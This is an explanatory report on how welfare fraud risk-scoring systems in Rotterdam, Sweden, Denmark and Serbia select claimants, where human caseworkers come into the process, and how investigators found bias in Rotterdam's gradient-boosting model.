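# Caseworker review of welfare fraud scoring in Rotterdam, Sweden, Denmark and Serbia

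## How benefit systems flag people and where a caseworker comes in

Welfare fraud scoring uses software to pick out benefit recipients and applicants whose claims officials should check for error or fraud. Agencies cannot look closely at every claim, so they have always had to choose which to check, using methods such as tips from neighbours, random draws or a caseworker's doubts about a document. Since the 2010s, several European agencies have given part of that choice to algorithms. Rotterdam, Sweden and Denmark used them to pick people for fraud investigation. Serbia built an automated register that alerts social workers to recipients whose entitlement looks doubtful.

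In all four places, officials could answer critics by saying that a person makes the decision. The city of Rotterdam wrote in *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms that Dutch authorities use, that an employee always did the research needed to judge a claim. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024), Anders Viseth, who oversees the Swedish fraud algorithm, argued that an investigation puts nobody at a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. Udbetaling Danmark (2024), which pays out 260 billion kroner in Danish benefits a year, replied to its critics that staff work through every control case by hand. Serbia's register leaves the outcome to a social worker, at least in theory, according to Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation*. These answers may all be true,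 but they leave open what it means for a human to decide when a machine has chosen whom the human looks at.

### One claim, from data to appeal

Ana, an invented claimant, lives with her small daughter and receives a supplement for single parents. Last year her brother lost his flat, registered at her address and stayed for two months. Ana's claim is correct, but the population register still lists her brother at her address even though he has moved out.

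The process starts when the benefit agency's software copies the address record into Ana's file, next to her income, her employment and whatever else the agency may collect. A clerk at the population register could stop the process here by deleting the brother's entry, and so could Ana by reporting it, but neither of them knows there is any reason to.

The next step depends on the type of system. A fixed-rule system checks Ana's record against the conditions of the benefit and flags her because two adults at one address do not fit a single-parent supplement. A scoring system compares her with people whom officials investigated in the past and gives her a risk score, a number for how likely error or fraud is. Suppose she gets 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because of the extra adult and partly because of her age and frequent moves, which break no rule. People chose the inputs and the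 cut-off and could change them to prevent every flag of this kind, but no official looks at Ana's case at this stage or can stop her individual flag.

The mismatch or the high score produces a flag. The next step, selection, determines which flags lead to an investigation. Software can do this alone by passing on everyone above the cut-off, or an official can review a list and remove names. According to the Algorithm Register, Rotterdam invited the highest scorers to an interview unless, for example, the city had checked them recently. An official who opened Ana's file at this point might notice the brother's dates and drop the case.

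If nobody drops the case, an investigator writes to Ana, asks for her lease and bank statements, and perhaps visits. This is the first time anyone hears her side. A letter from her brother's new landlord would probably settle the matter. An official, who may well be the investigator, then decides whether to leave the benefit alone, cut it, stop it or claim money back. If the decision goes against Ana, she can appeal and other people can correct the mistake, though by then she may have lived without the money for months. In Serbia, a person who loses social assistance has only fifteen days to appeal, and Amnesty International found that those who miss the deadline must wait three months before they can apply again.

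A person could save Ana's claim at five stages: the source record, selection, investigation, decision and appeal. At the scoring stage, people can only change the rules for everybody.

Udbetaling Danmark looks for pensioners who take their pension abroad without being entitled to. The agency says its software first discards 98 percent of all pensioners. The other 2 percent may go to manual control, in order of *undringsværdighed*, roughly "how much a case makes one wonder". Staff opened 351 control cases from that ranking in 2023, and the same check led to 36 decisions that year. Human judgement played a large part between the 351 cases and the 36 decisions, but no part in the first cut.

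### Selecting a case and deciding it

A benefit agency first selects whom to investigate and then decides what happens to their benefits. The phrase "a human decides" normally refers to the decision about benefits, while most criticism of these systems concerns selection, so the two sides can argue for a long time about different steps.

It is reasonable to argue that the decision matters more than the flag. Rotterdam stressed that its staff investigated everyone the same way, whether the model or another method had selected them. If the investigation is careful, a person with nothing to correct should keep the benefit. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, told Computer Weekly in 2024 that applicants who are entitled to a benefit will receive it whether or not the system flagged them (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*).

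One problem with the argument is that an investigation can harm people even when it clears them. Lighthouse Reports found that Swedish parents waited longer for their money while under investigation, and some could not afford essentials.

The other problem would remain even if investigations cost nothing. If investigators never made a mistake but their list sent them to one neighbourhood ten times as often as to the next, people in the first would still repay far more money than equally careless people in the second. No single ruling would look wrong, and a reviewer sees only the cases sent to them.

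The official also knows that a system has flagged the file, so they don't come to it entirely afresh. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Försäkringskassan's 2026 report to the Swedish government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, lists it as a particular risk that grows as a system becomes less transparent. The evidence on how strongly it affects caseworkers in practice differs from country to country.

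### Measures of error and parity

Arguments about these systems depend on a few simple ratios that are easy to mix up. The table uses invented numbers for two groups of claimants who make mistakes equally often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Something wrong with the claim | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing wrong with the claim | 900 | 900 |
| Flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Flagged, something wrong | 60 | 30 |
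| Flagged, nothing wrong (false positives) | 90 | 45 |
| Share of the group flagged | 15% | 7.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |

A false positive is a person, such as Ana, who is flagged although nothing is wrong with the claim. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people with nothing wrong, which for group A is 90 out of 900. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, which for group A is 60 out of 150. The same 90 people can therefore sound like a small problem or a large one. An agency can correctly say that it flagged only 10 percent of the people in group A with nothing wrong, and a critic can correctly say that 60 percent of the flags in that group were wrong.

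Demographic parity asks only whether groups are flagged at equal rates. Lighthouse Reports wrote it for the Rotterdam model as

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

where d = 1 means a high-risk rating and G marks membership of a group. The invented system fails, since it flags 15 percent of group A and 7.5 percent of group B. By precision it treats the groups identically. A faultless person in group A still runs twice the risk of an investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, governments often prefer measures of how reliable the predictions are, and civil rights groups often prefer measures of who bears the investigations. Demographic parity has a weakness too: it takes no account of how often each group makes mistakes. If group A really did make twice as many, a higher rate of flags would be much easier to defend.

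Settling that requires knowing how common mistakes are among people the system never flagged. Measuring this takes a random sample rather than flagged cases, because the algorithm has no influence on which cases are picked at random. This is why the random cases in the Swedish data matter so much.

Precision is the easiest of these figures to calculate in practice, because an agency needs only the results of its own investigations. Denmark's association of municipalities, KL, publishes a close equivalent. KL's *Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2025* reports that 25 percent of the cases from the national data unit led to a repayment claim or a future saving, compared with 40 percent of the cases that municipalities started themselves. This difference doesn't establish that caseworkers choose better than software, because the two routes may bring in different benefits and different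 kinds of suspicion.

"Something wrong" also includes more than fraud. The training data for Rotterdam's model put deliberate and accidental breaches under one label, and the Swedish data do not separate them either, so none of the precision figures measures the rate of fraud among flagged people.

### The four systems compared

| | Rotterdam | Sweden | Denmark | Serbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | City of Rotterdam | Försäkringskassan | Joint Data Unit of Udbetaling Danmark, which the company ATP administers | Ministry of Labour |
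| Benefit | Welfare benefit | Temporary parental allowance, for parents at home with a sick child | Pensions, child benefits, housing benefits and others | Social assistance |
| Years in use | 2017 to early 2022 | 2013 to summer 2025 | Since 2015 | Since March 2022 |
| Type of system | Machine-learning risk score | Machine-learning risk score | Many separate models and searches, some with machine learning | Matching of records against eligibility rules |
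| Who reviewed | Income consultants | Caseworkers and control investigators | Staff at Udbetaling Danmark and in municipal control units | Social workers at Centres for Social Work |
| Latest known status | Out of use | Out of use | In use | In use |

Serbia's register, the Social Card, gathers records from government databases, compares them with the conditions for social assistance, and notifies a social worker when the two do not match. Unlike the other systems, it does not compute a fraud score, and it was not trained on past fraud cases. A notification can still be wrong because a record can be wrong, so the Serbian case shows how human review handles bad data when no prediction is involved. The register was still running in June 2026, when *Social Card continues to push poor people out* (2026), by the human rights group The A 11 Initiative, noted that Serbia's Constitutional Court had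 yet to rule on a challenge the group had filed in April 2022.

Lighthouse Reports wrote that Rotterdam put its model on hold in mid-2021, while the Algorithm Register lists February 2022 as the end date. The city then looked into an improved model but gave up after finding that it could not rule out bias.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection of the parental allowance model in June 2025, and Försäkringskassan stopped using the model that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (18 November 2025) closed the case because Försäkringskassan had no current plans to bring the model back. Försäkringskassan told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to check the model against the EU's new AI law, and that it now receives absence data from employers. It is building those data into its checks of this benefit, according to its report *Rätt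 från början och en återbetalningsverksamhet i balans* (2026). It still uses other risk profiles, including one for sickness benefit.

The table's single column for Denmark covers many models. Udbetaling Danmark was reportedly running about 60 in 2019, according to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024). The Joint Data Unit also sends cases to the municipalities. The unit supplied 33 percent of the cases that municipal control units handled in 2025, according to KL.

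### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the later investigations

Much of the attention to such systems stems from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the *toeslagenaffaire*, which came to light in 2019. Dutch authorities had wrongly treated many families as fraudsters and made them pay back childcare money. Amnesty International, which investigated the affair, reported debts, bankruptcies and evictions among the families. Officials had used a machine-learning model as one way of selecting parents, though Lighthouse Reports cautioned that the extent of its role remains unclear. The Dutch data protection authority and Dutch media criticised the model for using income and whether a recipient was a Dutch national. After that, it was hard to treat selection as a merely technical step. When Lighthouse Reports tested Rotterdam's model, it chose some of the variables with this debate in mind.

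The later investigators had access to very different material. For *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Lighthouse Reports and partners including WIRED and the Rotterdam paper Vers Beton sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code, and it also handed over the trained model file. The journalists received the training data by accident, inside the source code of some charts. They could then run the model themselves, change one characteristic of a person and see how the score changed. They had no investigation results broken down by group, so they could test demographic parity but could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men.

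In Sweden, by contrast, Lighthouse Reports had the outcomes of investigations but not the model's code or inputs, so it could calculate who was wrongly flagged but could not tell why. Försäkringskassan turned down nearly every request for three years. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet then obtained data from the inspectorate that supervises the agency, which had used them for a critical report in 2018. The data gave the outcome for each of 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017, of whom 5,082 were selected by the model and 1,047 at random. The data were seven years old by the time of publication.

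Amnesty International studied Denmark's models without access to their code or outcomes. Its researchers received redacted documents about some of the models and held 34 interviews, including with officials, academics and benefit recipients. *How We Did It*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), describes how they asked for demographic data and results. The benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, answered that it did not hold the demographic data and that it overwrites its records of high-risk cases. The agency says it gave Amnesty considerable insight and withheld mainly the central algorithms, to avoid showing people how to evade detection. Even so, nobody outside the agency can work out a false positive rate for any group of Danish claimants.

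For Serbia, Amnesty International worked out how the register operates from tender documents, training materials, letters from the ministry and interviews, including four with social workers. It also read the case files of five people who had appealed. The 21 recipients it interviewed had all lost support after the Social Card law took effect, so their accounts help explain how a notification can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

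## How Rotterdam's model scored its welfare recipients

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by how likely it was that something was wrong with their benefit. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version with the city, which took over development in 2018. The model turned 315 pieces of information about a person into a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city invited people near the top of the list to an investigation interview.

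The two detailed accounts of the model describe different versions. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* analyzes the one that the city ran in 2020 and 2021. The city government's own report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), covers the version that the city tried out in 2017. The city retrained the model every year, and about 70 percent of the variables stayed the same between the two versions, so a finding about one is decent but imperfect evidence about the other.

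Obtaining the later version took nearly two years. Rotterdam first released the source code, the list of variables and its own evaluations. These were enough only for the partial audit in *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, a joint project of Lighthouse Reports and the broadcaster VPRO. The city released the trained model file later, when it faced possible court action. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds but accidentally included a copy in its charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public got a full picture of the model six years after the city started using it.

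### What counted as a breach

The project team trained the model on past cases to predict "unlawfulness", meaning that a person receives more benefit than they are entitled to. It decided against predicting fraud because the records did not always show whether someone had acted on purpose. In the code, a past case counted as unlawful if the investigation had led to a repayment claim, or if the city had stopped or adjusted the benefit. As written, the rule did not check whether an adjustment raised or lowered the benefit.

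The model predicted what an investigation would find, and the only results it could learn from were those that earlier investigators had recorded. This soon caused a problem, because the team's first data came from after the investigations. In an early model, people listed as living in "Suriname" or "Breda" broke the rules far more often than people listed in Rotterdam. Only Rotterdam residents are entitled to the city's welfare, so the city would not have paid these people if it had known where they lived. Investigators had most likely discovered their real addresses and entered them afterwards. The team then wrote a script, nicknamed Tardis after the time machine, to reconstruct what the city had known just before each investigation began.

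### How 500 trees produce one score

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions about their data. Each tree in Rotterdam's model had up to nine questions.

In an invented example, the recipient is a 29-year-old woman with one child who moved house four months ago. The first question in the tree is whether she is under 35. She is, so she goes down the left branch, where the next question is whether she has children. She does, so the third question is whether she has lived at her address for more than a year. She hasn't, so she ends up at a "leaf" with the value +0.04. A 60-year-old man would have gone right at the first question, and the next one might have been about how well he speaks Dutch.

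One small tree predicts very little, so during training the software builds each new tree to reduce the remaining differences between the scores and the known outcomes. Suppose the first tree gives a past recipient a score of 0.51, and investigators had found a breach, recorded as 1. The remaining error is 0.49. The second tree groups people whose errors run in the same direction and shifts their scores a little. The third does the same with the errors that still remain, and so on up to the 500th tree.

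To score a new person, the software collects one value from each tree, adds them up and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. In the usual version of the method, the formula is

S = S₀ + t₁ + t₂ + … + t₅₀₀

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

where t₁ to t₅₀₀ are the values from the trees and S₀ is a starting value that reflects how common breaches are in the training data. About half of the people in Rotterdam's training data had a breach on record, which makes S₀ roughly zero and starts everybody at 0.5. If the woman's 500 values add up to 0.3, she scores 0.57.

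The scores were useful mainly for ranking people, and a score of 0.57 does not mean a 57 percent chance that something is wrong with her claim. When the city investigated people at random, it found breaches in only about 21 percent of cases. If the training data differed from the real population only in its breach rate, a score of 0.57 would correspond to a chance of about 26 percent. (This is a calculation from the published rates, and the training data differed in other ways too.) Gemeente Rotterdam called the scores hard to interpret and said that staff should not use them for analysis or communication.

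The trees also make it hard to explain to someone why they scored high. People on different branches are assessed on different questions, so the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's. For example, WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that being male could raise some men's scores and lower others'.

Under the 2018 design, the data team delivered a list with three columns, for position, ID and score. It gave no reason for suspecting anyone. A tip from a neighbour at least gives an investigator something to check, such as an undeclared partner or a job on the side. The score did not show whether the concern was income or housing, although the project team suggested that a later version might. The income consultants who carried out the investigations therefore had no stated suspicion to confirm or refute. This may have made it easier to approach people with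 an open mind, but a consultant who found nothing could not tell which piece of data had been misleading.

### Caseworkers' notes among the inputs

Staff judgement was part of this process long before the interview. WIRED counted 54 variables, 17 percent of the total, that came from caseworkers' assessments of the people they were helping to find work. These assessments included motivation, the ability to convince others, and whether someone's appearance suited a job application.

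The model converted any written comment to 1 and an empty field to 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual for assessing people did not mention that their notes would be used in a fraud model or that praise and criticism would count the same.

An empty field could also affect a score. Lighthouse Reports found that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and that the missing comments slightly raised the score of one of its test profiles, a migrant worker. His score rose much more when a caseworker doubted that he would find a job. WIRED calculated that this opinion alone moved him up 3,290 places on a list of 30,000.

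The 2017 version relied even more heavily on staff activity. It used 97 variables, but nine largely determined the scores, and almost all of those nine described how much staff had dealt with a person. They included the number of appointments in the past year, the number of contacts about documents, and how fully staff had filled in the record of personal characteristics. High scorers in the trial averaged 51 recorded contacts about documents, compared with 27 in a randomly chosen group. The team was pleased and thought the model had extracted knowledge scattered across thousands of small entries. It also asked whether people with a lot of contact really broke the rules more often or were just more likely to get caught.

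This weakens the argument that human review is independent of the model. Rotterdam's income consultants made the decision about the benefit, but whom they saw depended partly on their colleagues' impressions of clients. A caseworker who recorded that a client needed help with confidence was unknowingly contributing to a fraud score.

### Past investigations as training data

The training data for the later version covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half had a breach on record, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample of welfare recipients, because most investigations start with some reason for suspicion. Only 52 were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative group of that size.

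The shortage of young people is awkward because age was by far the most important variable, with nearly three times the weight of the next one. WIRED argues that the model concluded that young people cheat from a sample too small to be of any use. That is a fair objection to the scores of people under 27. It doesn't dispose of the whole age pattern, though, since Lighthouse tested ages at ten-year intervals and found that scores fell as people got older, and the data contained thousands of people over 27. (The Algorithm Register entry for the model says that it did not process age at all. That can't be true of the version Lighthouse tested, in which changing a person's age changed the score.)

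Rotterdam found some of the cases in its training data through random draws, some through anonymous tips, and some through themed checks, such as a check of all the men on welfare in one postcode area. If it had found cases in the same way for everyone, a high share of breaches in the data would do little harm to the ranking. But suppose that men and women break the rules equally often, in 21 percent of cases, and that the city checks 1,000 men at random and 1,000 women after tips. It finds 210 breaches among the men. People who are reported are more likely to have broken the rules, so it finds perhaps 500 among the women. A model trained on these records would rate women as a higher risk than men, even though no investigator had made a mistake or treated anyone unfairly. Nobody outside the city knows which groups this affected, because Rotterdam declined to say how it had selected the people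 in the data.

The results of each year's investigations then became training data for the next year's model. People with high scores were investigated, and any breach found became a new example of rule-breaking. Someone with a low score might have had just as much wrong with their claim, but the model got no example of it unless the city found the problem another way.

In the 2017 trial, all 151 high scorers whom the city investigated already appeared in its fraud records, whether because of a single report or a full investigation, compared with 31 percent of the random group. The number of earlier investigations was one of the model's nine main variables, and Gemeente Rotterdam noted that people with a previous investigation seemed more likely to have a breach, whatever the outcome of that investigation. Even if an income consultant cleared somebody completely, the file would still show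 one more investigation the next time the model ran.

The project team warned that people would find it hard to stop being treated as suspects, that the city would keep missing groups it was not already seeing, and that a self-reinforcing loop could develop. It suggested building two models, one for repeat cases and one for people with no history. Rotterdam's random checks, which continued alongside the model, partly addressed the problem by adding people the model would not have selected to the training data, but they supplied only part of that data.

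### Accuracy compared with random selection

Internal documents that Lighthouse Reports obtained put the model at 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random. This sounds impressive until one works out what it means for precision. The following is an inference, and it assumes that "accurate" refers to precision. With a base rate of 21 percent, a model that does 50 percent better would have a precision of

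0.21 × 1.5 = 0.315

or about 32 percent. If the city investigated 1,000 people from the top of such a list, it would find breaches in 315 cases and nothing wrong in 685. Random selection would have given 210 and 790. The model would therefore have found 105 additional breaches per 1,000 investigations, while more than two thirds of the people it flagged had nothing wrong with their claims.

In the trial, the city picked 151 people at random from the thousand highest scorers and another 101 from all recipients. It mixed the two groups and did not tell the investigators who belonged to which, so the model's flag could not influence their checks.

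| Result of the 2017 trial | High scorers | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 151 | 101 |
| Benefit stopped | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Benefit stopped or money claimed back | 40.4% | 30.7% |

The city concluded that the model worked. The overall difference in the bottom row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time if the model were no better than random selection (p = 0.13). The difference in stopped benefits is much harder to attribute to chance (p < 0.01). The model was therefore probably better than random selection, but its advantage in this trial was about a third, and the groups were small.

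By the time officials went through the lists, 8 percent of the high scorers had left welfare for work or study, compared with 3 percent of the random group. The team suspected that the model was finding people who were about to get a job as well as people who had broken the rules, and worried that employment staff would object if the city summoned their most promising clients for a fraud check.

The base rate is also uncertain. It was 31 percent in the trial's random group, 24 percent in an earlier random sample, and 16 percent in a newer one that covered a single part of the city and about 1,000 investigations. At a base rate of 16 percent, a model that does 50 percent better than random selection would be right in 24 percent of the cases it selects.

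Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, looked at a standard chart that plots the share of breaches the later model catches against the share of faultless people it wrongly flags. She called the result "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the 50 percent figure is right. But by either account, most of the people the model flagged had nothing to correct, and only the city's income consultants could find that out.

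### The top 10 percent and the thousand investigated

Lighthouse gave two conflicting figures for how many people the city selected for investigation. It wrote that the city referred the top 10 percent of the list, which would be 3,000 of 30,000 people, but also that the city selected about 1,000 a year on average, which is closer to 3 percent.

An appendix to the methodology largely resolves this. Rotterdam typically investigated between 1,000 and 1,500 of the highest scorers a year, and might not investigate the same person in consecutive years. If the city skipped the people it had investigated the year before and continued down the list, it would cover the top 3,000 in two or three years. The top 10 percent is therefore best understood as the people the city could investigate in that time. The city's 2018 business case assumed about 3,000 investigations a year based on the model, but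 the later figures suggest that it never reached that number.

Officials also removed names before anyone received an invitation. For the trial they removed 242 of 700 people, among them 85 who no longer received welfare, 85 whose benefit the city had suspended and 31 whom it had recently investigated. This human review changed who was investigated, but the main reasons for removal were practical, and nothing suggests that officials checked whether a particular flag was justified. According to Gemeente Rotterdam, officials did not consistently apply even the rule against investigating someone twice within a year.

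### Two tests for bias

Lighthouse Reports tested all 315 variables in two ways, counting a person as flagged if their score fell in the top 10 percent of the training data.

The first test measured demographic parity on real people's records. This shows which groups are flagged more often but not why, since women on welfare may differ from men in age, housing and many other characteristics.

The second test changed only one characteristic. Lighthouse made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Any difference in scores between the copies must come from how the model treats gender. The table gives the main results, along with a figure from WIRED for parents in the first test.

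| Groups compared | Real people | Copies that differ in one respect |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch language requirement not passed, against passed | Almost 2 times as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times |
| Poor Dutch on all language variables, against good Dutch | No figure given | 2.2 times |
| Women, against men | Women flagged more often | 1.25 times |
| Parents, against people without children | Slightly over 2 times | Small effect (10.9% of copies with one child flagged) |
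| Financial problems, against none | More than 2 times | No figure given |

Language had the clearest effect. About 20 of the model's variables concerned it, including a code for each person's language. Half of the people in the data had the code 0, which raised their chance of being flagged, and the city could not explain what the code meant. None of the inputs recorded ethnicity, but language can act as a proxy for it. Nationally, 51 percent of people on municipal welfare have a non-Western migration background and 9 percent have a Western one, so poor Dutch in this population is a good indication of where someone's family comes from. In 2021, *gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's own court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had named low literacy as a proxy that could lead to biased results. Rotterdam later agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant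 background, but pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly.

Parenthood shows why it helps to have both tests. Parents were flagged about twice as often as other people, yet making everyone a parent of one child in the data hardly changed the results. Most of the gap came from other characteristics that are more common among parents, such as a past relationship.

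The evidence on gender is mixed. Being a woman raised a recipient's score when everything else stayed the same, but it is less certain whether women faced more investigations in practice. When Lighthouse repeated its tests on synthetic data, artificial records that resemble the real ones, the model was slightly more likely to flag men in the first test. In the city's 2017 trial, women made up 53 percent of all recipients but 44 percent of the high scorers.

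The effects grew when Lighthouse combined characteristics. WIRED started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th on a list where 30,000 was the highest risk. Changing his sex to female raised the rank by 4,542 places, adding two children raised it by another 2,134, the end of a long relationship by 3,267, and trouble paying bills by 1,959. The resulting single mother, "Sara", ranked at about 28,700, well inside the riskiest 10 percent. Her rank is an estimate because Lighthouse had to simulate the full list from the average and spread of the city's scores.

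Mothers with financial problems were almost three times as likely to be flagged as men with the opposite characteristics. When Lighthouse changed everyone's record in the data to that of a migrant mother, more than 26 percent scored above the threshold for being flagged, over five times the share for a single Dutch man. Many of these traits would normally be reasons to offer someone help. An advisory commission whose opinion appears in Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023) said it would allow more profiling variables if the city re-examined people to provide a service rather than out of suspicion.

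Without investigation outcomes, Lighthouse's tests could not rule out that the groups with higher scores also had more breaches, in which case some of the difference in flags would reflect what the model was meant to detect. Outcomes alone would not have settled this, because Lighthouse did not know which people the city had picked at random. It also ran the tests on the model's training data, where scores were higher than among recipients in general. Changing one trait for everybody produced some unlikely profiles, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler. Tests with synthetic data and with other cut-offs mostly gave similar results, so the broad pattern probably does not depend on the choice of data or cut-off.

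The size of the bias may well have varied from year to year. In *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Versluis (2025) trained similar models on Lighthouse's synthetic data, compared 13 profiles, and found that small changes in the inputs or their weights could change the bias considerably. The thesis had no data on real fraud outcomes, so it shows how unstable such a model can be, but not how Rotterdam's model behaved in any given year.

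Rotterdam could have run a version of the first test itself. Its code included a script that checked whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top 10 percent. The handbook for the city's data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that it never used the script. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, told WIRED that staff had run similar checks and had found some groups over-represented. The city changed its selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model. Removing variables could have only a limited effect, because other data also reflected a person's poor Dutch, including caseworkers' estimates of how soon that person would find work.

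## What happened to people Rotterdam's model flagged

Under the procedure Gemeente Rotterdam set out in 2018, the city's data scientists put a new ranked list on a server four times a year but never dealt with the people they scored. The Work and Income department, which runs the city's welfare, collected the list, updated it, and gave names to its re-examination team on request. Income consultants then invited people to an interview, which the city calls a *heronderzoek*, or re-examination.

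### From the list to the invitation

In the 2017 trial, a data delivery error meant that the city picked people using benefit records that were six months old, so some people on the list had already left welfare. The city fixed the error, and the department also checked the list again shortly before the re-examination team received it.

Staff could drop a case at this point, before anyone had contacted the recipient. In the trial, they removed 242 people whom they thought it impossible or undesirable to investigate. The main reasons the city gave, such as a suspended benefit, cover 201 of these removals. The city did not explain the other 41, which may have involved someone's judgement of an individual case. For later lists, it decided to apply its exclusion rules after the model had ranked everyone, so that staff could see whom each rule removed and why. This made exclusions easier to trace,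 but the procedure did not assign anyone to check whether a high score made sense. The bare list of scores would also have given staff little basis for such a check.

The income consultants probably didn't know who had a high score. The city kept this from investigators during the trial. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), a review of privacy risks, the official who carries out a re-examination does not know how the city selected the person. It is not clear whether anyone outside the city ever checked that this was the daily practice between 2018 and 2021. The project's step-by-step handbook doesn't help answer this, because it was for data scientists and covered how to produce a list and retrain the model. The department also received an overview of data types and sources with each list, but no one could tell from it why a particular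 person ranked high.

Hiding the selection method from consultants leaves little room for automation bias, because a ranking they don't know about can't sway them. But it also meant they could review only the claim, not why the person was flagged, so a wrong address or careless note that had pushed someone up the list could do so again on the next list.

Recipients knew even less. In 2021, Rekenkamer Rotterdam found that they could not clearly see what part the algorithm had played in their invitation. Asking at the interview would not have helped if the consultant didn't know either. It is unclear what reason, if any, the invitation letters of those years gave. Lighthouse Reports noted that some recipients requested their own records under data protection law, and one man waited five months for his scores.

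### The interview and what could follow

Recipients had to bring documents to the interview. *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a WIRED story whose reporting the Pulitzer Center supported, follows a 44-year-old mother of three under the pseudonym Imane. She had an interview in October 2021, a few weeks after abdominal surgery. She had no printer, so she went to the library to print her lease, several months of bank statements, and copies of her Dutch and Moroccan passports. According to Imane, the two investigators told her she had brought the wrong statements and pressed her to log in to her bank account in front of them. When she refused, they suspended her benefit until she sent the right statements two days later.

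A recipient could lose money before anyone had found anything wrong. Two years earlier, Imane had lost her benefit for a month after an investigation. She could pay only the rent, borrowed food from neighbours, and asked her 16-year-old son to take a job.

The model ranked Imane as high risk, and WIRED presents her as someone it flagged. The model may also have led to the interview in October 2021, since the city was still finishing investigations from its last list that year. This is less certain, because the city had already put the model on hold.

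The city describes re-examinations differently. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the city council that takes its title from a newspaper report, the mayor and aldermen insisted that a re-examination is not a fraud investigation. They described it as a periodic conversation in which an income consultant checks whether the benefit still fits the person's situation and mostly finds mistakes that need correcting. They wrote that social detectives carry out fraud investigations, which always start from a concrete report or signal and have never involved an algorithm.

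This distinction has some merit, since the two kinds of investigation have different staff and methods. But the city itself called its project "analytics uitkeringsfraude" (welfare fraud analytics), and one of its stated aims in 2018 was to catch more fraudsters. The procedure can also end with the city stopping a benefit that someone needs for rent, which matters more to that person than what the procedure is called.

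It is hard to tell how many flagged people went on to a tougher investigation, because neither the city nor Lighthouse Reports explains how cases moved from one team to the other, or how often. Lighthouse found that some cases involved only documents, such as bank statements and proof of address. Others led to home visits in which fraud investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes, presumably to see whether someone else lived there. If the city's account is right, a flagged person had such a visit only after the interview or another source raised a specific suspicion. In 2018, the project team still described passing a case to another department midway as an idea for the future.

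The trial gives the best picture of how these interviews ended. Of the 151 high scorers, 34 lost their benefit and 36 had to pay money back, on average €2,576. Since 61 people had at least one of these outcomes, nine must have had both, and the other 90 kept their benefit without repaying anything. People in the random group who had to repay owed €3,187 on average, so there is no evidence that the model found larger debts. (Only 25 people in that group had to repay, so a few large claims could account for the difference.)

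Some of those 90 people may still have broken a rule. The project team suspected that investigators often left a case unfinished because they had no leads, even though something was wrong. It also thought the re-examination method was poor at detecting undeclared partners. The trial's results therefore depend on how thorough the investigators were as well as how good the model was.

Only rough totals are available for the years after the trial. Lighthouse Reports wrote that since 2018 the city had "automatically" investigated thousands of people with high scores and had ended the benefits of hundreds. "Automatically" slightly overstates it, because staff removed some names before the investigations. In 2019 Rotterdam imposed 2,400 benefit penalties, which can be fines or the complete loss of a benefit, on people from all selection routes. By 2021 the number had dropped to 749. The city had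 paused the model but had also loosened its rules on gifts from family and on adults sharing a home, so the pause can explain at most part of the drop.

### Pepita Ceelie's re-examination

Pepita Ceelie's case is clearer than Imane's because WIRED reports that the model did select her. She lives in Hoek van Holland, which is part of Rotterdam, and was 61 when WIRED published the story. She had been chronically ill and exhausted for ten years and used a mobility scooter whenever she went out. The city first investigated her in 2015 and found nothing wrong.

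In 2021 the model flagged Ceelie and the city investigated her again. She says she had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The investigators took more than five months to close the case and again found nothing wrong.

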